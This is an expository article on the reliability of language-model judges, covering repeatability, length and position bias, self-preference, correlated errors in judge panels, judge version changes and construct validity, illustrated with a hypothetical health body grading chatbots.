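*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models grade every item three times with random sampling on. On MT-Bench, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items and had an alpha of 0.563. Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.265. Repeatability also depended on the criterion. On summaries of news articles, two of the models were fairly steady when rating coherence and factual consistency, but all three were erratic on fluency.

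How much this matters depends on what the verdicts are for. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 500 answers are so borderline that the judge's verdict on each is a coin toss. The chatbot's monthly score would typically move by about 0.7 percentage points by chance. That is tolerable in a ranking of 1,000 chatbots, but not if the health body withdraws a chatbot over a single dangerous answer.

A model can give highly repeatable scores that agree poorly with people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. LLaMA-3-8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average. All the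 answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to better chatbots.

### Length bias

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested model judges for length bias. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

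All 21 judges of 2026 had a length bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, and Norman and colleagues conclude that the problem has shrunk substantially, at least for pairwise comparisons with their instructions. This is encouraging, but a correlation is a weaker test than the padded lists. Longer answers are sometimes better, and a fair judge should then prefer them, so a correlation near zero could come from a judge that ignores length or from one that penalizes long answers that deserved to win. Changing only the length of an answer distinguishes these two cases.

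### Testing judges with altered answers

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, free software released in February 2026, automates tests of that kind. It uses a language model to rewrite answers whose scores are known. Some rewrites should change the verdict, such as one that makes a harmless answer break the rubric. Paraphrases, longer or shorter versions, extra blank lines and different indentation should leave it unchanged. A person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before it goes to the judge. The software also submits exact copies to test repeatability.

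Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. The judges did better at yes-or-no questions about harmful content than at scoring school essays from 1 to 6. Dev and colleagues also report that changes in layout reduced reliability more than changes in wording did, which would be worrying because chatbots format their answers differently.

The evidence for that last finding is thin. Most tests used ten items, so one item moves a judge's score by ten points. The scores also measure how often judges gave the expected grade, which they often failed to do even on unaltered text. On the essays they averaged 37.5% on exact copies and between 35% and 52.5% on the three layout tests, so the layout changes can't explain much of the error. On HarmBench, the set of requests for harmful help, scores did fall, from 68% on exact copies to between 50% and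 62% on the layout tests.

The most useful results come from transcripts of agents, which the software edited to add or remove a rule violation. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 inserted violations, while the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 corrected transcripts. A missed violation lets a dangerous agent through, while a false flag wastes a reviewer's time. That difference matters to a buyer, but accuracy alone doesn't show it, because Opus and Gemini both scored 0.813. People had to correct by hand 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations, largely because the model that wrote them tended to avoid producing harmful content.

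### Item response theory applied to judges

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, ask whether a judge's scores contain a stable signal at all. They use a version of the model that examiners apply to tests, with the roles changed. The graded answers take the place of the test-takers, and different wordings of the judge's instructions take the place of the items. The probability that the judge gives an answer at least score k is

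P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

where θ is the quality of the answer as this judge perceives it, β_k is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes likelier than not, and α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad with that wording. The researchers compared the original instructions with three trivial variants, which had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms.

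The model yields two diagnoses. *Prompt consistency* is how much the spread of quality within each score changes from one wording to the next, as a fraction of its average, and Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10. *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error:

ρ = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average squared error)

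They accept 0.70 or more. A judge that fails only the first test is too sensitive to wording, which better instructions may fix. One that fails the second can't tell the answers apart well enough on that criterion.

None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion. When asked to judge, yes or no, whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, all seven had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. GPT-4o passed both tests on three of the four criteria for summaries.

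The judges had high marginal reliability on images (0.80 to 0.96) but were very sensitive to wording. On one image-quality criterion, their estimates of quality sometimes fell as human scores rose. Marginal reliability depends only on the judge's own scores, so it can be high even when the judge consistently measures the wrong thing.

### Where judges do well

The most favourable results come from simple tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as judges on 534 items in eight categories. The judges decided, for example, whether an answer promotes illegal activity, gives away personal information or matches a reference answer. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Several open models with 32 billion parameters or more, and a few smaller ones, came close. The paper concludes that model judges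 are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

Chance doesn't explain this result, because about half the items in each category had each label. The verdicts were also stable. When the researchers ran the 12 best models five times with three sets of instructions, agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. Smaller models were slightly more consistent than larger ones, though the larger ones were usually more accurate.

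The study is limited because one person wrote all the labels, every verdict was yes or no, and some categories were tiny (34 jailbreak attempts, for instance). Some models refused to grade harmful material, and content filters blocked so many inputs to OpenAI's reasoning models that the researchers had to drop those models. Even so, the contrast with MT-Bench makes sense, because whether an answer contains somebody's home address is a much clearer question than which of two travel posts is better written. This suggests that the health body can trust a judge sooner with "Does the answer name a symptom that needs urgent help?" than with "How good is this advice?"

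### Remedies

Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias directly. The cautious version counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. This doubles the number of gradings and discards many verdicts when the judge is biased. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 36.7% of JudgeBench items when the order was swapped, so more than a third of its verdicts would become ties.

The cheaper version puts the answers in random order and relies on position bias to average out. This keeps the ranking fair but brings the systems' win rates closer together. If a judge picks by position alone in 30% of cases, a chatbot that deserves to win 70% of its comparisons will win 64%. Neither version corrects a judge that prefers the wrong answer in both positions.

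Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict reduces random error. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test of whether summaries were faithful to their articles, taking the majority of three runs raised every judge's accuracy; Qwen3-32B's rose from 79.4% to 80.6%. If its errors had been independent from run to run, its accuracy would have reached roughly 89%. The judge evidently made most of the same mistakes each time, and more repeats would not correct those.

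Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts more repeatable but not more correct. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that it hurts accuracy, but the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. It also hides which verdicts were close, which is a stronger argument against relying on it.

Clearer instructions mainly reduce a grader's sensitivity to the wording of its prompt. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o more detailed criteria for how natural a reply sounds, its prompt-consistency score fell from 0.28 to 0.10 (lower is better), and to 0.01 when it also had to reason step by step. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the reasoning step made consistency worse on all five criteria. Biskupski and Kleber likewise found that the largest models made good use of complex instructions, while most small ones did better with simple ones. Marginal reliability usually changed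 little with more detailed instructions, but it improved when the rating scale went from 3 points to 5. A 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

Instructions can also change what the judge measures. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, faithful rewordings of a prompt hardly affected the results. But when the prompt required a tie whenever two final answers matched, the judge declared a tie every time, no matter how much better the reasoning was in one of them. Both versions would give highly repeatable verdicts, so the tester has to decide which one measures the right thing.

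In a 2023 test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first for 65% of pairs. Adding three sample judgments to its prompt raised this to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues didn't use the method for their main results, because the longer prompts cost four times as much and could introduce new biases.

Asking a judge to check its own verdict doesn't seem to work. Biskupski and Kleber asked six models to review and correct their first verdicts and explanations, and nearly all the combinations of model and instructions did worse afterwards. F1 fell by only about 0.01 for GPT-4o, and fell most for two of the smallest models.

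## Favouritism and shared errors among models

A judge can give repeatable verdicts and agree fairly well with people overall, and still be unfair to particular systems. Many of the health body's 1,000 chatbots probably run on a few popular models, and its judge may well come from one of the companies that make them. If the judge scores related models too highly, the chatbots built on those models will have an unfair advantage every month.

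### Favouritism or better answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. If a judge gives chatbots built on its own model an average of 8 and all others an average of 7, it may be biased, or those chatbots may give better advice. A tester needs a separate measure of quality to tell which.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported self-preference in the leading models of its time. They could also tell their own writing from other texts more often than chance. Training models to be better or worse at this raised or lowered their self-preference in proportion, which suggested that judges favour a text because they recognise it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more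 often, but much of the time those answers were better. The harmful cases, where a judge preferred its own wrong answer, occurred mostly on questions that the judge was bad at answering.

Cases where a judge model wrongly picks its own answer need a closer look, because its total number of wins can understate how often this happens. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and its answer is better on 60 and worse on 40. It picks itself on 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, or 70 times in all. That is only 10 more wins than it deserved, because the 16 undeserved wins are partly offset by the 6 better answers it overlooked. Even those 16 may have nothing to do with authorship, since the judge probably finds these questions hard and may be guessing.

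In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour their own bad answers because they wrote them. They replaced each bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. For example, suppose a judge wrongly prefers its own answer to a rival's in 16 of 40 cases. If it prefers the replacement to the rival's answer in 14 of the 40, authorship accounts for only 2 of the 16 undeserved wins. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, it removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

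That average understates some judges' bias because it includes others that favoured the replacement answer over their own. On MMLU, the remaining bias grew with the size of the judge, from 2.8 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 19.3 for the largest. The largest model had only 50 wrong answers to test, so its figure is imprecise.

### Twenty models judging themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked whether more capable models are fairer judges. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders, and the researchers measured the rate at which it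 chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline from this rate, which was how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers, choosing itself in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

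Many models that were good at judging quality were still biased. Of the thirteen that picked the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with an obvious difference in quality, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at spotting the better answer and also the most biased towards itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are often more biased, but their comparison of answer quality with self-preference shows no clear relationship.

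The baseline is meant to remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for numbered lists, but it does not. Each outside answer is the designated one as often as it is the alternative, so these preferences cancel out of the baseline and remain in the judge's verdicts on its own answers. A judge that prefers lists and writes lists would therefore appear to favour itself. It would also favour unrelated chatbots that write lists, so the health body could not solve the problem by stopping the judge from grading related models. The quality scores also came from models, although three human experts agreed with 79.8% of the classifications of pairs as equal or unequal in a sample chosen to be difficult.

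Asking judges to reason before deciding has given mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it made some Qwen models worse. Yang and colleagues had more success by making the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then going with the majority of those five choices. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average, though most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat.

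### Relatives and students

Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and the student can keep detectable traces of its teacher, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favour students trained on their outputs. The bias was stronger for small students and on some types of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. A tester who avoids using a model to judge itself can therefore still have a biased judge, particularly if the developer hasn't disclosed the source of the training text.

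Evidence about whole model families is less consistent. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B gave its own lower scores. Llama and Mistral judges showed no bias towards their own families. The self-preference was small, but similar in size to the 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of them ranks higher.

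Testers can look for family bias by having judges from different families grade the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses such a design, in which no judge grades its own outputs. Suppose judge A gives chatbots from its own family an average of 8.0 and those from family B 7.0, while judge B gives the same chatbots 7.6 and 7.4. Judge A rates family A higher by 1.0 points, and judge B by only 0.2. Neither the quality of the answers nor the overall harshness of a judge can explain that difference of 0.8. The difference doesn't show which judge is at fault, and testers would need human labels on some of the answers to find out.

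*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. But it warns that the bias may persist because different families learn from overlapping text.

A judge can also favour similar models because it makes the same mistakes they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

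These shared mistakes distort scores when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker chatbot gets 60 right and fails the other 40, including all 20 that the judge failed. If it gives the judge's wrong answer on 12 of those 20, it scores 72. A stronger chatbot gets 90 right, but the judge rejects 10 of those answers because its own answers to those questions are wrong. If the chatbot shares 6 of the judge's other wrong answers, it scores 86. The gap between the chatbots shrinks from 30 points to 14. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated more accurate ones.

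### Panels of judges

A natural remedy is to have several judges vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the chance that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all err on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the extra judges add nothing. A panel can also do worse than its members. Suppose that, out of 100 items, 30 are split into three groups of ten, and a different pair of judges is wrong on each group. If the judges make no other errors, each is wrong on 20 items, but the majority is wrong on 30.

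Repeated verdicts from the same judge have the most similar errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit of eight judges, measured the correlation between errors in repeated verdicts, where 1 means the judge always errs on the same items. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges.

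One Qwen3 judge scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of voting, because the judge was already wrong more than half the time, and extra independent votes should make such a judge worse. The audit's predictions are stronger evidence that errors are correlated across votes. On LLMBar, predictions of repeated-vote accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points. Accounting for the measured correlation reduced the error to 0.8 points. Panels of different models also fell short of what independent voting would achieve.

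### What a panel is worth

Researchers often describe a panel by the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

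The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a tester needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and the average panel member was right only 67.5% of the time, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad judge.

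When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, so disagreement is still a useful sign that a nurse should check the answer.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem of shared errors. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's typical errors, also helped little, closing at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

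*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger correlations among newer models. The table shows its results on 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Average judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
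| All eleven together | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Three judges with 92% accuracy and independent errors would reach 98.2% by majority vote. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 gained only about one percentage point by voting. Some of their shared errors may come from faulty labels, because good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. But on a second test, about safety, their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, which is below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

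Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent but did not always produce the best verdicts. All eleven judges together did better than the three strongest on the safety test (71.3%) but worse on RewardBench. The equivalent number of judges therefore isn't enough to predict a panel's accuracy, which also depends on how good the judges are and which of them fail together.

Different judges' votes on the same question shouldn't count as independent evidence. If ten judges each compare two chatbots on 100 questions, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 questions. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference when they treated every vote as independent, but not when they counted each question once.

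Models share errors when they answer questions as well as when they judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### When the judge changes

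Models from the same family can also give different scores, which becomes a problem when a tester replaces a judge with a newer version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread), contrary to the common expectation that newer judges are stricter. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong proposals higher than Gemma 3 did.

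Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a tester who read only the comments would not have noticed the repeated score. The same version worked normally when it graded computer code.

Switching to a new version of the judge replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Part of this was ordinary inconsistency, since grading again with the same version also changed the list. Compared with regrading, the new version increased the share of proposals replaced by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

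Replacing a judge model with a newer or larger one doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. In the July 2026 audit, only 2 of 18 such upgrades reliably improved accuracy, and both were from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version. None of the nine upgrades between MiniMax releases reliably improved accuracy.

If a provider changes the judge without notice and a chatbot's score falls, the health body has to find out whether the chatbot or the judge caused the fall. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Because the answers and labels don't change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 trials. A simpler method, which runs an ordinary significance test after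 every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of trials where nothing had changed, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Linking old and new scores

When the change is planned, the health body can grade a common sample of saved answers with both judges before it switches. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 gradings are enough for a first check. Adapted to the chatbots, their procedure works as follows:

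1. Choose at least 24 answers, and preferably more, that range from dangerous to excellent and cover the usual kinds of question.
2. Grade each answer at least twice with each judge, using the same instructions. The repeats show how much each judge varies on its own.
3. Check whether the new judge still separates good answers from bad. If more than half the answers get the same score, don't use it.
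4. Compare the rankings. If the two judges agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, the new judge has changed the order. Keep the old judge, or regrade the old answers with the new one.
5. If the order is stable and only the level has moved, fit a conversion from old scores to new ones and test it on answers that were not used to fit it.

The simplest conversion is a straight line:

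new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

If the common sample gives γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.8, a chatbot that scored 8.0 in March would have scored about 7.2 with the new judge. An April score of 7.2 therefore shows no decline, and a score of 7.6 would be an improvement.

Converting the old scores works better for averages than for individual answers. For the two Qwen versions, a conversion based on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed more than three quarters of the average difference, but a straight line explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. For Gemma, even 80 proposals usually weren't enough to correct the average. No conversion of the old scores can restore the order of two answers that have changed places, because the old scores contain no information about what the new judge objected to.

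A switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows how much error can remain when the procedure recommends a conversion. The new judge was stricter, and 33% of proposals switched between pass and fail. A conversion that allowed for a nonlinear relationship, fitted on 48 proposals, reduced this to 19%. That may be acceptable for tracking the average of 1,000 chatbots over time. If the health body uses the scores to withdraw individual chatbots, it should regrade their old answers with the new judge. Regrading all 1,000 chatbots would take another 500,000 gradings for each month it wants to compare.

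## Whether a score measures what it is named for

Careful linking can keep the health body's scores comparable for years, but it doesn't show what the scores measure. A column headed "safety of advice" might very consistently rank the chatbots by how cautious they sound rather than by how safe their advice is.

### Construct validity

Psychologists worked on this problem, which they call construct validity, long before anyone tested chatbots. A *construct* is the ability or tendency that a tester wants to measure, such as anxiety or medical judgement. The tester cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from test responses.

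Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating, but one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. The psychologist can do this by comparing a threat of failing with a threat of losing money, which should produce different results if the test measures ambition.

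Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. He described two main threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the construct, as the health body's test would if no question required a chatbot to ask for more information. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores also depend on something outside the construct. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when a chemistry exam written in difficult prose penalizes poor readers, or too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test.

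*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to machine learning. One of its examples is software that US health providers use to pick patients for extra care. The software estimates how much a patient's care will cost and uses this as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the same level of need led to lower costs, and only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black. A model like this can predict costs accurately and still measure need poorly.

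A test can have external validity without construct validity. Suppose the health body's judge rewards a confident tone. Chatbots that score well on the 500 questions might score equally well on real patients' messages because they sound confident there too, so the results would carry over even though they measure tone. Conversely, a test might measure knowledge of medicines accurately, but its results might not carry over if it lets each chatbot reason for several minutes when the public version answers in seconds.

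### The argument from human agreement

Testers often defend a judge model with an argument like this:

1. People's verdicts track the quality of answers.
2. The judge's verdicts match people's verdicts.
3. Therefore the judge measures quality.

The first premise depends on what testers ask people to do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who study generated text have never agreed on how to collect human judgments. It cites a review of twenty years of such studies, which found vague instructions and criteria that were defined inconsistently or, in some studies, not at all.

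Many researchers check AI judges against SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency, meaning whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written, from 1 to 5. One later paper had its judge score fluency from 1 to 3 and include spelling and word choice. Another used scales up to 5 and up to 100, and a third gave its judge no definition of fluency. All three compared their judges with the same human ratings, although the judges had different tasks from the raters.

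The evidence for the second premise, given in earlier sections, is that strong judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but much less often on close calls. But a judge can match people's scores without applying their criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models applied a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and confused fluency with relevance. Good summaries tend to be both fluent and relevant, so a judge that confuses the two can still give scores that correlate with people's.

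A judge's agreement with nurses who are usually right doesn't establish how often the judge is right. Suppose the nurses grade 80 of 100 answers correctly and the judge agrees with them on 85. The judge could be right about as few as 65 answers, if all 15 disagreements are on answers the nurses graded correctly, or as many as 95, if all 15 are on answers they graded incorrectly. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking one measure against another that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security.

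Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about psychiatrists' ratings, which may be "no more valid than the test" that psychologists check against them. They also described how a new instrument can become better than the standard it was first checked against. People first accepted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch, for example on melting points, and physicists worked out why. A judge model might likewise become more accurate than the nurses, but showing this would take evidence other than agreement with them, such as whether patients who followed the advice came to harm.

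### Two conditions for a valid judge

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a more direct test, which is to make a small edit to a text and see how the verdict responds. A valid judge has to meet two conditions. It must keep its verdict when the edit leaves the construct alone, and change its verdict when the edit alters the construct. This gives two rates:

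S = share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Chen and colleagues call S *invariance* and R *sensitivity*. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges, so they insist on reporting the two rates separately.

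The construct in the experiment is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "Results suggest the method may reduce noise." Changing it to "The method reduces noise" should change the verdict, because the claim is now too strong. The verdict should stay the same if the original sentence is only put in bold type, since that doesn't alter the claim.

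Three people read 478 pairs of sentences, each an original and an edited version. Without knowing which was which, they judged whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. Their raw agreement was 85%. The researchers kept the 246 construct-changing edits and 96 construct-preserving edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed. Separate model families wrote the edits, checked them and acted as judges.

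Seven judges then graded the sentences, which the paper describes as covering four domains. The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off, chosen so that the verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the construct-preserving edits. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning that the verdicts almost always stayed the same after edits that preserved the construct, but also after about two thirds of the edits that changed it.

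| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extends the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Deletes the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turns one observation into a general rule | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widens the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Adds a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
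| Removes a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorders the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Makes the style more formal | No | 5.3% |
| Changes the formatting | No | 2.9% |

All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. If this also holds for medical advice, a judge would often miss the difference between "this may be safe" and "this is safe". Developers who tune answers to a judge can raise their scores without raising quality, because some differences in quality don't affect the score.

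The exact rates depend on the judges and the cut-offs. The judges were mostly small, cheap models, with R ranging from 0.093 for the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 0.561 for the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do considerably better. A looser cut-off would catch more of the important edits but also produce more false reactions. Some judges may have detected a change and still given the same grade because they used so few different grades. The paper gives no separate results for its four domains, and it covers only one construct.

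The construct-preserving edits don't include longer versions of the sentences, so the S of 0.945 doesn't measure the effect of padding. The researchers had planned to use longer versions, but the three annotators disagreed about whether the added words changed the claim. One thought that describing something more precisely also changes what a sentence says about it.

Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the second condition for judges before, although RAND's test with inserted rule violations came close.

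### Labels that surface features can predict

Researchers could have missed the judges' low sensitivity because the labels they use to check judges are partly predictable from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers each set of labels marks as better. One program used only the length of each answer, another counted features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and a third used fragments of three to five characters. The table shows the best result for each set, compared with 50% for guessing.

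| Label set | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper reports this range, 55% to 67%, for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no comparable figure. The third program also had access to some content, because many short words fit in five characters.

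RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove clues such as answer length. It was designed to stop longer answers from having an advantage, but the better answer is now usually the shorter one, and a program that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. The same program scores closer to chance on RM-Bench, because RM-Bench includes every answer in three styles and compares answers across styles.

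The problem is worst when labels record how a text was produced and nobody has checked them by reading the text. In one such set, built by some of the same researchers, the simple programs predicted 99.6% of the labels. The health body would risk this if it asked a model for 500 good answers and 500 bad ones, then labelled each answer according to which kind it had requested. If the good answers all came out longer, a program that only counted words would appear to be excellent at judging quality.

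These results are compatible with the study of 21 judges, which found almost no length bias, because that study measured the judges' preferences, while Chen and colleagues measured clues in the labels. A judge can have no length bias and still be checked against labels that can be partly predicted from word count. Its agreement with those labels is then weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

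On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs. That is 29 to 35 percentage points better than guessing, but only about 12 to 18 points better than the program that used only surface features. The comparison is approximate because the two studies selected their pairs differently. The judges clearly responded to something beyond the surface features these programs could use, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that high agreement isn't evidence of valid evaluation goes too far in this case.

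Predictable labels aren't necessarily wrong. People may prefer longer answers because they like length, or because longer answers more often contain what they need, and Chen and colleagues couldn't tell which. The health body can still check how well an answer's word count predicts its nurses' labels before it relies on any agreement figure.

### Vague names and overlapping tests

Even a perfect judge can't make a test valid if the questions don't fit the construct or if nobody has clearly defined it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model tests from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no definition that most researchers accept. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that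 their test measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Borrowed questions can also narrow a construct without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

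The review required a good deal of judgement. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a statistic similar to kappa. The review also excluded tests that companies published without a conference paper.

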